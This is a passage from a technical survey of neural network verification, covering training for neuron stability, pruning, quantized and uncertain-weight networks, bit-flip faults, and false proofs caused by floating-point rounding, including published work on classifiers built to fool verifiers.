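Training can affect analysis and search time more than the choice of bounding method does. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* points out that when training modifies a network, the proof applies to the modified network and not to the original. That is fine if people will use the modified network, but it doesn't help someone who has to verify an existing one.

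L1 regularisation pushes many weights to zero or close to it. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues measured its effect in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, using the MILP verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. They began with a digit classifier trained on adversarial examples and added one change at a time. For each image, the verifier tested whether altering each pixel by up to 0.1 could change the label. "Building" is the time taken to compute LP bounds and write the MILP.

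| Training | Test accuracy | Unstable neurons | Building (seconds) | Solving (seconds) | Images proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples only | 99.17% | 1,518 | 651 | 2,970 | 19% |
| L1 regularisation added | 99.00% | 505 | 79 | 22 | 82% |
| Very small weights set to zero | 98.99% | 503 | 19 | 12 | 89% |
| Rarely switching ReLUs replaced | 98.94% | 278 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 92% |
| Penalty on unstable neurons added | 98.68% | 101 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 94% |

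The top row covers only 100 images, with a limit of an hour each, while the other rows cover 10,000 images with a limit of two minutes. Even so, the improvement from L1 regularisation is very large, and the regularisation lowered accuracy by only 0.17 percentage points.

Setting the smallest weights to zero left the number of unstable neurons almost unchanged but reduced building time by three quarters and solving time by almost half. This is probably because each equation has fewer terms, which makes every linear program quicker to solve. To find ReLUs that rarely switch, Xiao and colleagues counted how often each one was active on the training images. They replaced a ReLU with zero if it was active on fewer than 10% of the images, and with its pre-activation if it was inactive on fewer than 10%.

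Plate and colleagues found an even larger difference between L1 regularisation and bound tightening on their optimisation problems. The table compares each change with otherwise similar networks that lacked it. The time ratio is again a geometric mean over problems solved both with and without the change.

| Change | Problems solved before | Problems solved after | Solving time ratio | Change in share of stable neurons |
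|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP-based tightening | 911 of 1,080 | 912 of 1,080 | 0.57 | +5.5 points |
| L1 penalty of $10^{-7}$ | 151 of 360 | 287 of 360 | 0.28 | +21.3 points |
| L1 penalty of $10^{-5}$ | 151 of 360 | 352 of 360 | 0.11 | +12.2 points |
| L1 penalty of $10^{-3}$ | 151 of 360 | 349 of 360 | 0.03 | +37.9 points |
| 10% dropout | 217 of 240 | 146 of 240 | 5.8 | −20.4 points |

Raising the penalty from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-5}$ made Gurobi faster even though the gain in stable neurons was smaller, probably because the pre-activation ranges became about five times narrower. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, had the opposite effect. It encourages the network to do the same job in several ways, which leaves the solver with more cases to check.

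Strong penalties made the networks less accurate, especially when approximating the bumpiest of the three functions. Moderate penalties had little effect on accuracy and sometimes improved it.

### Pruning

Pruning removes weights or whole neurons after training, usually followed by more training to recover the lost accuracy. Removing a neuron also removes its switch from the MILP. Removing a weight leaves the switch in place unless the neuron has lost all its incoming or outgoing weights, but it still affects the bounds. With interval arithmetic, the width of a neuron's pre-activation range is

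$$u - l = \sum_j |w_j|\,(\overline{h}_j - \underline{h}_j).$$

Every term is zero or positive, so setting a weight to zero can only narrow the range or leave it unchanged. A ReLU never widens a range, so the effect carries over to later layers. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* proves this for any set of removed weights, as long as the others stay fixed. Further training can widen the ranges again, although they stayed narrower in the paper's experiments.

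A neuron's interval bounds can narrow even when its true range widens. In the six-ReLU example, $c = h_1 - h_2 - 0.5$ is always 0.5, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −3.5 to 4.5. Setting the weight on $h_2$ to zero leaves $c = h_1 - 0.5$ and narrows the computed range to 0.5 to 4.5, which is enough to show that the neuron is stable. But $c$ now varies over that whole range, so the network computes a different function.

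The researchers trained more than 1,000 networks, each with about 10,000 to 200,000 weights and biases, and again used a solver to find the lowest output. Pruning made Gurobi 10 to 10,000 times faster, with the largest gains on the networks that were hardest to solve before pruning. The free solver HiGHS showed the same trends.

The largest unpruned networks often reached the two-hour limit. Removing 60% of the neurons was enough to make them solvable if the training had used a penalty designed to empty whole neurons. Removing the neurons with the smallest weights worked at 80%. Removing individual weights instead worked only when 99% of them were removed.

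Pruning reduced accuracy least in wide, shallow networks. In the smallest deep, narrow networks, removing 99% of the weights raised the average error by up to 70 percentage points, enough to make a network useless. With so few neurons per layer, pruning can cut every path that carries some piece of information.

The paper's results also partly contradict the case for L1 regularisation. On networks with about 50,000 parameters, L2 regularisation followed by pruning balanced accuracy and speed as well as L1 or better. At a penalty of $10^{-4}$, with pruning of individual weights, the median rise in error was 0.5 percentage points for L2 and 8.4 for L1. At $10^{-2}$, both ruined the network. L1's advantage is that it pushes weights to zero by itself, which matters less when a later pruning step will remove small weights anyway. The researchers treat the choice as something to test for each problem.

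The break-even rule also applies to pruning, with extra training time replacing analysis time. The researchers found that heavy pruning of a large network can be worthwhile if many optimisation runs will use it. For a single run, light pruning or none often gave the best balance of accuracy and total time, because one faster solve could not save as much time as the extra training took.

### Training for stable neurons

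Training can also target stability directly. The last change that Xiao and colleagues made to their digit classifier was to add a term for each neuron to the training loss:

$$-\tanh(1 + l\,u).$$

The function $\tanh$ maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. If a neuron's bounds have the same sign, their product is positive and the term is negative. The term is almost −1 for bounds of 1 and 3, and almost 1 for bounds of −2 and 3, whose product is −6. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss, which pushes both bounds towards the same side of zero.

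The bounds have to be quick to compute because training recalculates them at every step, so Xiao and colleagues used interval arithmetic. Its ranges are too wide, so the penalty affects some neurons that are already stable as well as all the unstable ones.

This penalty reportedly made verification 4 to 13 times faster on digits, counting only solving time. The speedups are much smaller when they include the time for building the MILP, most of which presumably goes on computing bounds. In the table, the perturbation is the largest change allowed to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

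| Images and perturbation | Speedup in solving | Speedup including building | Test accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 13.1 | 2.9 | 0.26 points |
| Digits, 0.2 | 8.3 | 3.0 | 0.30 points |
| Digits, 0.3 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 0.42 points |
| Colour images, 2/255 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 3.52 points |
| Colour images, 8/255 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 10.24 points |

Building took longer than solving in all five cases after this training. On a larger digit classifier with a perturbation of 0.1, building took 157 seconds per image and solving took 0.27 seconds.

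An analysis requiring less computation might have been enough for such networks. On the smaller digit classifier, with a perturbation of 0.1, the verifier used linear programs and found an average of 101 unstable neurons per image. An improved form of interval arithmetic, which cancels terms that pass through always-active neurons, found 105. The linear programs identified only about four more stable neurons per image, although they would also have given tighter ranges for the neurons that remained unstable.

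A stronger penalty speeds up solving but lowers accuracy. With about four times the weight on the penalty, the digit classifier had 16% as many unstable neurons as a network trained without it. Solving was 65 times faster, and test accuracy was one percentage point lower.

The results for colour images are harder to judge. At a perturbation of 8/255, the penalty raised the share of images that the verifier could prove robust from 7% to 20%. But test accuracy fell from 51% to 40%, and the share of images that withstood a strong attack fell from 31% to 27%. The original network may therefore have been more robust, but the verifier could not prove it within two minutes per image.

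In *Training for Verification*, Xu, Mozumder and colleagues (2024) compared 18 ways of training for stability, combining each of three methods with six ways of estimating which neurons are unstable. The first method is the penalty from Xiao and colleagues. The second, bias shaping, changes a neuron's bias just enough to move its nearer bound to zero. For example, if a pre-activation ranges from −0.2 to 2.2, adding 0.2 to the bias makes the neuron always active. The third, stable pruning, removes neurons whose upper bound is only slightly above zero. After bias shaping or stable pruning, training continues so that the other neurons can adjust.

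The tests used three image classifiers and three leading verifiers: α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB and nnenum. On a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, the penalty raised the share of stable neurons by more than 26 percentage points without reducing accuracy. With six hidden layers, the increase was 55 points. On a convolutional network for colour images, most neurons were already stable, and the best method that preserved accuracy raised the share by only about one point.

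The best combinations let a verifier solve up to 5.9 times as many problems, or run up to 14 times faster, without any loss of accuracy. Giving up about one percentage point of accuracy raised the largest speedup to more than 30 times. These figures come from the best of many combinations on particular networks, so anyone choosing a method in advance should expect smaller gains. The researchers also chose perturbation sizes that made the queries hard, because they had found that verifiers could solve about nine in ten of the 2022 competition's queries within 30 seconds, which leaves little time to save.

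Most of the methods added little to the training time. The exception was the penalty combined with optimised linear bounds, which made training more than five times longer and was too slow to use on the convolutional network. The faster interval and symbolic methods gave some of the best results, so tight bounds during training do not seem worth the extra time.

Verification times for two trained networks are also hard to compare because the same property may be true of one and false of the other. The method in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024), for example, trains neurons to behave the same way when the input changes slightly. On one digit classifier with a perturbation of 0.3, it kept more than half of the neurons stable, while competing methods kept almost none stable. But a network trained only on adversarial examples took less time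 to verify on average, because the verifier quickly found that many of its properties were false.

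## Ranges on weights: fixed-point networks and networks with uncertain weights

Weight ranges add nothing to an ordinary query, but they can shrink the solver's formula when the solver handles numbers bit by bit. They are also part of the query itself when the exact weights are unknown.

### Arithmetic with a limited number of bits

Quantization turns a network's weights and neuron values into small integers, typically of four to eight bits, so that the network can run on cheaper hardware. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, describe what one neuron does:

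1. It multiplies each input by an integer weight, adds the products and adds the bias.
2. It divides the sum by a power of two and rounds down.
3. It replaces a negative result with 0, and any result above $2^N - 1$ with $2^N - 1$.

With $N = 6$, the cap is 63. A sum of 1,000 divided by 16 is 62.5, so the neuron outputs 62. This capped activation, called ReLU-N, has three cases, one more than a ReLU.

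Because of rounding, a proof about the network in exact arithmetic may not hold for the quantized version. Rounding also turns each activation into a staircase, and the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of bits. Linear programming works well for an activation with two straight pieces but very badly for a staircase. Henzinger and colleagues therefore write the network as an SMT formula over bit vectors, which are whole numbers with a fixed number of bits. If quick heuristics fail, the solver translates the formula into logic about individual bits, where wider numbers need more variables and more logic for every addition and multiplication.

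The range of a sum determines how many bits it needs. If the magnitude of a sum never exceeds $M$, a signed number needs

$$1 + \lceil \log_2(M + 1) \rceil$$

bits. Suppose that a neuron has 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image, and that each input is at most 255. If the weights have magnitudes up to 127, the sum can reach $784 \times 255 \times 127 = 25{,}389{,}840$, which needs 26 bits. If the weights only go up to 15, the limit is 2,998,800 and 23 bits are enough. With 22 bits the largest possible number would be 2,097,151, so a sum of 2,998,800 would wrap around to −1,195,504 and the neuron would wrongly output zero. The range therefore has to be proved, not estimated.

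### Three ways to simplify the formula

Before writing the formula, Henzinger and colleagues use interval arithmetic to compute a range for every value from the exact weights and the query's input limits. They chose intervals over linear bounds because the cap adds a second kink, which makes linear bounds less effective. The cap also keeps interval errors from building up, since a neuron's output lies between 0 and $2^N - 1$ no matter how loose the range of its sum is.

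These ranges show which cases of the activation can never occur, and the formula can leave out those "dead branches". If the value $x$ entering the activation lies between $l$ and $u$, and the cap is $C = 2^N - 1$, the rules are:

| Range of $x$ | Simplified activation |
|---|---|
| $u \leq 0$ | $0$ |
| $l \geq C$ | $C$ |
| $l \geq 0$ and $u \leq C$ | $x$ |
| $l < 0 < u \leq C$ | $\max(0, x)$ |
| $0 \leq l < C < u$ | $\min(C, x)$ |
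| Any other range | $\max(0, \min(C, x))$ |

The first three rows are activity facts, adapted to an activation with three cases. (The paper appears to have swapped $l$ and $u$ in the third condition. Taken literally, its version would also cover a range of −5 to 5 and allow negative outputs.)

The ranges also set the bit widths. Earlier encodings used $2k + \log_2 n + 1$ bits for each sum of $n$ products of $k$-bit numbers, whatever the weights were. For 784 inputs and 8-bit numbers, this rounds up to 27, one more than the 26 bits calculated above. A neuron's actual weights often allow an even smaller width, because many are far below the maximum. But the width depends on how far the sum can get from zero, not on how much it varies. A sum that always lies between 1,000,000 and 1,000,100 still needs 21 bits, even though it can take only 101 values.

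The remaining simplification uses the weights alone. Multiplication takes many bit-level operations, and quantized weights often repeat, so some products can be reused. Two 8-bit weights chosen uniformly at random are equal about 0.4% of the time, compared with 0.00000004% for ordinary floating-point weights. If a neuron feeds 64 others through random 6-bit weights, those weights take about 41 different values on average, so about 23 of the 64 multiplications are repeats. Products can also be reused for some weights that differ. For example, if the formula already contains $3x$, shifting its bits one place to the left gives $6x$.

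### Dead branches mattered far more than bit widths

Henzinger and colleagues tested 6-bit image classifiers with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. Each query checked whether changing every pixel by up to a given number of steps could change the label. The table compares their encoding with an earlier one on images of digits and clothing. Both encodings used the SMT solver Boolector, with the SAT solver CaDiCaL for the bit-level logic.

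| Steps per pixel | Digits, earlier encoding | Digits, new encoding | Clothing, earlier encoding | Clothing, new encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 of 99 | 99 of 99 | 44 of 87 | 76 of 87 |
| 2 | 20 of 99 | 94 of 99 | 7 of 90 | 73 of 90 |
| 3 | 2 of 96 | 71 of 96 | 1 of 43 | 27 of 43 |
| 4 | 1 of 97 | 54 of 97 | 0 of 44 | 18 of 44 |

The paper reports a speedup of up to three orders of magnitude. On digits, the median time fell from 8,803 seconds to 5, but the slower time comes from running the earlier encoding with Lingeling, an older bit-level program. With CaDiCaL used for both encodings, the median fell from 2,798 seconds to 5, a speedup of about 560 times, and the mean fell from 3,931 seconds to 90, a speedup of about 44 times. These ratios probably understate the gain, because the median and mean leave out timeouts and the new encoding solved many harder queries that the old one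 never finished.

The researchers then switched off one technique at a time on the 391 digit queries. The times again exclude timeouts.

| Version | Queries solved | Total time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on | 318 | 7.9 |
| No removal of repeated multiplications | 316 | 7.7 |
| No reduction of bit widths | 315 | 5.1 |
| No removal of dead branches | 88 | 83.2 |
| No interval analysis | 107 | 126.0 |

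Reducing the bit widths added only three solved queries, while removing dead branches added 230. Total time was higher with the reduced widths, though the three extra queries could explain the difference if each took about an hour.

The two minor techniques may even do harm on their own. Without dead-branch removal, they solved 88 queries, while the earlier encoding, which has none of these techniques, solved 115 with the same solver. Henzinger and colleagues suggest that the extra links both techniques create between variables may make Boolector's fast initial local search less effective.

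Narrower numbers may still help in other settings. In an earlier paper from the same group, dropping the lowest bit of every variable halved the solving time on average. But dropping the lowest bit changes what the network computes, whereas a proved range removes only surplus bits at the top. Those bits are all copies of the sign, so a solver can probably simplify them easily.

### Does quantization make verification harder?

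Henzinger and colleagues also proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard if the property can be any bit-vector formula. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and most computer scientists think it is larger.

The proof encodes logical formulas that alternate between "for all" and "there exists". With $k$ "for all" variables there are $2^k$ cases to check, and the proof packs their answers into a single number with $2^k$ bits. One bitwise operation on such numbers then evaluates part of the formula in every case. The query stays short because it only has to specify the bit width, and even a width of $2^{100}$ takes 31 decimal digits to write.

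No real network uses numbers that wide. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, argue that the PSPACE result is widely misunderstood. They proved that verification at fixed precision is NP-complete for both linear and bit-vector properties, the same class as for networks with exact arithmetic. Henzinger and colleagues attributed the PSPACE-hardness to the quantized network, but Alsmann and colleagues attribute it to the richer language for properties. Since bit-vector properties remain in NP at fixed precision, the hardness seems to require very wide numbers as well as the richer language.

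Verifying an ordinary robustness property of an 8-bit network falls under the NP-complete case, so the PSPACE result doesn't explain why such networks have been so slow to verify in practice. A more likely cause is their staircase activations, which rule out the linear methods that work for ReLUs.

### Later work on quantized networks

Some later methods avoid bit-level formulas. According to *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026), QVIP (2023) writes the fixed-point weights and operations as integer linear constraints. The 2026 paper targets Ising solvers, which minimise an energy function of two-valued variables. Its exact encoding needs $\lceil \log_2 \kappa \rceil$ of these variables for an activation with $\kappa$ pieces, so a staircase activation with 64 steps needs six. In integer programs, the number of such variables usually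 grows in proportion to $\kappa$.

*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) instead bounds the error that quantization introduces, using zonotopes, which are shapes that record how several values vary together. Suppose quantization never changes any output by more than 0.1. If the correct label's score in the original network exceeds every other score by more than 0.2 throughout the input region, that label also scores highest in the quantized network, which then doesn't have to be verified bit by bit.

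Ranges and signs of weights also appear in Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Model Checking*, who use small quantized networks as proofs that a hardware design behaves correctly. An SMT solver called Bitwuzla has to check each proof. They use the ranges of weights and neuron values to make every bit vector wide enough to prevent overflow, so in their work the ranges are there for correctness. Negative numbers turned out to slow Bitwuzla down considerably. Giacobbe and colleagues therefore split each weighted sum into two sums with only non-negative weights and subtracted one from the other:

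$$\sum_j w_j x_j = \sum_{w_j > 0} w_j x_j - \sum_{w_j < 0} |w_j|\, x_j.$$

They report that this made the check faster, but they don't say by how much or give times for different bit widths. The 2020 experiment still seems to be the only one that isolates the effect of reducing bit width.

### When each weight can take a range of values

Weights can be uncertain because a fault can change a number in memory, analog chips reproduce every weight slightly inaccurately, or someone may have tampered with the training data. It can also be useful to prove a property once for a whole family of similar networks. In each case, the property must hold for every input in the region and every set of weights within the stated intervals.

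Interval arithmetic extends to this case with one additional rule. Suppose that a weight $w$ lies between $a$ and $b$, and its input $x$ between $c$ and $d$. For any fixed $x$, the product $wx$ changes linearly with $w$, so its extremes occur at $w = a$ or $w = b$. At each of those ends the product is linear in $x$, so the extremes occur at $x = c$ or $x = d$. Therefore

$$\min(ac, ad, bc, bd) \;\leq\; wx \;\leq\; \max(ac, ad, bc, bd).$$

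For example, let $w$ be between 0.9 and 1.1, $x$ between 1 and 2, and the bias −0.5. The four products of the endpoints are 0.9, 1.8, 1.1 and 2.2, so the pre-activation lies between 0.4 and 1.7. The neuron is therefore active for every input and every network in the family. If $w$ were between −0.1 and 0.1, the pre-activation would lie between −0.7 and −0.3, and the neuron would always be inactive.

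Such proofs get harder as the number of inputs grows. If the pixel values of an image add up to 100 and each weight can be off by up to 0.01, the uncertainty extends a first-layer neuron's range by 1 in each direction, even when the image is fixed. Wider weight intervals therefore tend to reduce the number of stable neurons, which a helpful extra fact would increase.

### Linear bounds with uncertain weights

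CROWN and DeepPoly also need changes. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, give a version of CROWN in which every coefficient is an interval. The benefit shows up in the neuron $c = h_1 - h_2 - 0.5$ from the six-ReLU network, where $h_1 = x_1 + x_2 + 3$ and $h_2 = x_1 + x_2 + 2$. Suppose that the two weights into this neuron can each be off by 5%, so that

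$$c = w_1 h_1 - w_2 h_2 - 0.5, \qquad w_1, w_2 \in [0.95, 1.05].$$

Interval arithmetic gives a range of −3.75 to 4.75. Substituting the formulas for $h_1$ and $h_2$ gives

$$c = (w_1 - w_2)(x_1 + x_2) + 3w_1 - 2w_2 - 0.5.$$

The first coefficient lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and $x_1 + x_2$ lies between −2 and 2, so their product is at least −0.2. The remaining terms are at least $2.85 - 2.1 - 0.5 = 0.25$. So $c$ is at least 0.05, and the neuron is active throughout the family. With a 10% error, the neuron would no longer be stable, since $w_1 = 0.9$, $w_2 = 1.1$ and $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ give $c = -0.4$.

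Both earlier neurons in this example are stable. For an unstable neuron, CROWN uses the sign of the coefficient to choose between the ReLU's upper and lower lines. If the coefficient could be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.2, neither choice is safe, so Sosnin and colleagues replace the neuron with a constant bound on its output. If the output is between 0 and 2, for instance, the term contributes between −0.2 and 0.4. This bound is always valid, but the term no longer depends on the inputs, so it can't cancel against other terms.

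The adapted CROWN isn't always tighter than interval arithmetic. Suppose an uncertain weight between −1 and 1 multiplies the difference of two inputs that both equal 1. Interval arithmetic works forwards, so it computes the difference first and multiplies 0 by the weight to get 0. CROWN works backwards, so it first multiplies each input by the weight. It then treats the two copies of the weight as unrelated and gets a range of −2 to 2. Sosnin and colleagues found that CROWN tended to do better on deep networks and interval arithmetic sometimes did better on shallow, wide ones. They run both and keep the tighter bound for each value.

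The adapted version takes at most four times as long as ordinary CROWN. It could therefore be faster than analysing five or more networks separately, if its looser bounds still prove the property.

### Ranges that come from training

Sosnin and colleagues use these bounds to find out how much damage an attacker could do by altering training data. Their method follows the training run and keeps an interval for every weight:

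1. At the start, each interval contains only the weight's initial value.
2. For each batch of data, the method bounds the gradient over every set of weights in the current intervals and every change the attacker could make to the batch.
3. It moves each end of the interval by the update that widens the interval most.

For example, if a weight lies between 0.50 and 0.52, its gradient lies between −0.1 and 0.3, and the learning rate is 0.1, the new interval runs from 0.47 to 0.53. Intervals never get narrower, so the guarantees are weak after long training runs. The method also assumes the attacker does the worst possible damage to every weight at once, which no real attack could do.

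In one test, the researchers fine-tuned a classifier of retinal scans with 6,000 images per batch. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above that of the original model until an attacker could mislabel about 600 images in each batch. But on handwritten digits, a competing method that trains 3,000 separate models gave guarantees that were at least as good in every setting.

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, use the same kind of intervals for a different purpose, to bound how much a trained model's loss could change if someone replaced training examples. From this bound they derive a limit on the expected gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. In both papers the weight ranges define the set of networks that the proof has to cover, so the question of how much time they save does not apply.

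### Products of two unknowns

If a weight and the neuron value it multiplies can both vary, their product is not linear, so linear constraints can't describe it exactly. The points $w = 0.5$, $x = 2$ and $w = 2$, $x = 0.5$ both satisfy $wx = 1$, but any set defined by linear constraints that contains them also contains their midpoint, $w = x = 1.25$, where the product is about 1.56.

When weights can vary within intervals, verification means deciding whether some choice of weights, together with some permitted input, produces an unsafe output. Wurm proved in 2026 that this problem is complete for $\exists\mathbb{R}$, a class that contains NP and is probably larger. The hardest problems in $\exists\mathbb{R}$ include deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a solution in real numbers.

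The result holds even without ReLUs, for networks whose neurons output their weighted sums unchanged. Such networks are easy to verify when the weights are fixed. The result holds even when the input is fixed and only the weights vary.

The proof builds a network that can express two kinds of equation, $a + b = c$ and $ab = 1$. Deciding whether a list of such equations has a solution, with each variable in a given range, is already $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete. The sum is easy to state as a condition on outputs. The product needs a weight that the network uses in two places:

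1. The network's only input is 1. Multiplying it by uncertain weights produces neurons with the values $a$ and $b$.
2. A further uncertain weight $q$ multiplies the neuron with value $a$, giving $qa$.
3. The same weight $q$ also multiplies the input, giving $q$.
4. The output condition requires $q = b$ and $qa = 1$. Together these mean that $ab = 1$.

Convolutional layers share weights in this way, so the assumption is realistic. Wurm leaves open whether the problem is equally hard when each weight appears only once and has its own interval, or when only one weight is uncertain.

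Narrowing the intervals doesn't help in the worst case, since the result still holds when their widths shrink in inverse proportion to any fixed power of the number of weights. For ReLU networks, the corresponding problem of deciding whether every choice of weights is safe is complete for $\forall\mathbb{R}$, the class of complements of problems in $\exists\mathbb{R}$.

Adding the weights as variables to the usual MILP doesn't work. Wurm also concludes that the problem can't be reformulated as a polynomial-size MILP unless $\exists\mathbb{R}$ equals NP. The alternatives are methods for polynomial problems, such as splitting the weight intervals into pieces and bounding each one. This is a worst-case result, so we can infer little from it about how hard a typical trained network would be.

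### Bit flips

Memory faults in quantized weights avoid this difficulty because each fault leaves only a limited number of possible values. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, consider attackers who flip bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight can change it from 85 to −43. For any given set of flipped bits, the network has constant weights, so an MILP can cover all the possibilities exactly by using switches to choose among them.

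Their tool, BFAVerifier, tries a faster method first. It puts an interval around all the values a weight could take and runs a version of DeepPoly that allows for uncertain weights. If this doesn't prove the property, Gurobi solves the exact MILP.

An interval can include values that a bit flip cannot produce. For example, a 4-bit weight of −1 has the bits 1111, and flipping one of them gives 7, −5, −3 or −2. The interval from −5 to 7 also includes 0 to 6, which cannot occur. BFAVerifier can divide such an interval into smaller ones. Here, the interval from −5 to −1 and the single value 7 would cover every case much more tightly.

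One interval can cover every possible fault in a weight. If an attacker can flip up to four bits of an 8-bit weight, that weight alone has $8 + 28 + 56 + 70 = 162$ possible faults. The alternative is to build a separate network for each fault and check it with ordinary DeepPoly. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on digit classifiers and ACAS Xu networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons. Using intervals was up to 30 times faster and proved a similar number of properties, including some that the separate checks left undecided.

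This is the clearest evidence that weight ranges can save time. The saving comes from replacing many queries with one.

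## Errors caused by facts that are false

A false fact can rule out every counterexample to a false property, and the solver then reports that the property is proved. For example, suppose that a network computes $100\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.999)$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, and the property is that the output never exceeds 0.05. Every $x$ above 0.9995 is a counterexample, and the output reaches 0.1 at $x = 1$. An analysis that keeps only two decimal places stores the bias as −1.00, computes an upper bound of $1 - 1.00 = 0$ for the pre-activation, and reports that the neuron is always inactive. The solver therefore replaces the ReLU with zero. A counterexample would now need $0 > 0.05$, so the solver reports that the property holds.

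Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no equally simple check for the verdict "proved".

The same false fact can also arise without rounding. An analysis could correctly prove that the neuron is inactive for $x$ up to 0.5 and then wrongly apply that result to the whole range. It could also test 1,000 random inputs and treat the neuron as always inactive because none activates it. The neuron is active on a thousandth of the range, so there is a 37% chance that all 1,000 inputs fall outside the active part.

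### Rounding errors in ordinary networks

Most programs store real numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits (about 16 in double precision and 7 in single precision). Each operation rounds its result, so the order of operations can change the final value. In double precision, $(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3$ comes out slightly above 0.6, while $0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)$ gives 0.6. A neuron that subtracts 0.6 from this sum is active with the first order and outputs zero with the second.

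Rounding can make a fact false in two ways. The verifier's own rounding can make its bounds slightly too narrow, or the bounds can be correct in exact arithmetic but wrong for the program that runs the network, because that program also rounds.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for such errors in MIPVerify, the MILP verifier that Tjeng and colleagues built. They trained one classifier on digits and one on colour images, and attacked each image in three steps:

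1. They darkened the image until MIPVerify could only just prove that small perturbations would not change its label.
2. They used MIPVerify to find the permitted perturbation that brought the network closest to a wrong label.
3. They made tiny random changes to that perturbed image, staying within the permitted region, until the real program gave a wrong label.

Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 images from each dataset, with five different programs for computing the convolutional layers. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a counterexample that MIPVerify had ruled out. Colour images accounted for 66 of these and digits for 16. The least accurate program, which uses a fast method called Winograd convolution, accounted for 32 of the 82. Because they chose images at the edge of what MIPVerify could prove, the failure rate for ordinary queries is probably much lower.

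CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the darkened ones, so its looser bounds happened to protect it from some errors. To produce an error in CROWN, Jia and Rinard built a network in which one neuron's largest possible pre-activation is exactly zero. CROWN proved that this neuron is never active. But on all five programs, rounding made its pre-activation slightly positive for some inputs, enough to change the label.

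To save time, verifiers often merge always-active neurons into the next layer by multiplying weight matrices in advance. This attack exploits the fact that the merged computation rounds differently from running the layers one after another. REDNet also merges neurons this way, so its guarantee that the reduced network gives the same output as the original holds only in exact arithmetic.

### Networks designed to fool a verifier

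An attacker who controls the weights can cause much larger errors. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes a neuron that adds a huge number $\omega$, its negative and a bias of 1. The correct sum is 1, so the neuron is active. But if $\omega$ is $2^{54}$, $\omega + 1$ rounds to $\omega$ in double precision, so computing $\omega + 1 - \omega$ from left to right gives 0. The real program adds the bias last and gets 1, but a solver may add the numbers in another order and conclude that the neuron is inactive.

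Zombori and colleagues tested 8,500 combinations of weights, running MIPVerify with three different MILP solvers. All three missed the counterexample every time. Since a weight of $2^{54}$ would look suspicious, they also spread it over 20 or 50 layers, which reduces the typical weight to about 6.5 or 2.1. At the smallest value of $\omega$, all three solvers still missed the counterexample in more than 92% of these networks, and at larger values they missed it in every network.

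The neuron then served as a hidden switch in a digit classifier. If the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network shifts its predicted label by one. The query allowed each pixel to change by 0.1, so every test image had a counterexample. MIPVerify reported an error rate of 4.38%, the same as without the switch, but the correct figure was 100%.

They defend against this by randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion. The two huge terms then differ by far more than the bias of 1. In about half the cases the difference is negative, which turns the switch off permanently. In the other half the switch still works but no longer depends on rounding. MIPVerify then detected it on 98.3% of the test images. The classifier's accuracy did not change. However, this defence targets one particular attack, and Zombori and colleagues expect that others are possible.

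A more accurate verifier would not solve the whole problem. An attacker can design a network that behaves correctly in exact arithmetic but flips its labels on one type of processor because of how that processor rounds. A proof about the exact network would be correct but would not protect anyone who runs the network on that processor.

### Wrong answers from current verifiers

In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot (2026) tested four existing verifiers and their own, JET, which is designed to account for rounding. They used nine of the 100 queries in SAT-ReLU, a benchmark from the 2025 competition that tests whether verifiers give correct answers, with a limit of five minutes per query. They switched off the quick attacks that many verifiers use to look for counterexamples before the main search.

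| Verifier | Processor | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | CPU | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN | GPU | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| NeuralSAT | CPU or GPU | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT | CPU | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT | GPU | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Marabou | CPU | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET | CPU or GPU | 2 | 0 | 7 |

All five wrong answers were false proofs on the same two queries. In the competition, α,β-CROWN had answered every query in this benchmark correctly, with its attacks enabled and a MILP solver doing the main search. A quick attack therefore saves time and also prevents a false proof when it finds a counterexample first.

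Nine queries are too few to estimate how often these tools fail. Tsao and Talbot attribute the wrong answers to rounding, but they did not rule out ordinary programming errors. The results for PyRAT fit their explanation, since only its CPU version controls rounding, and the two extra answers its GPU version gave were both wrong.

### Outward rounding and safety margins

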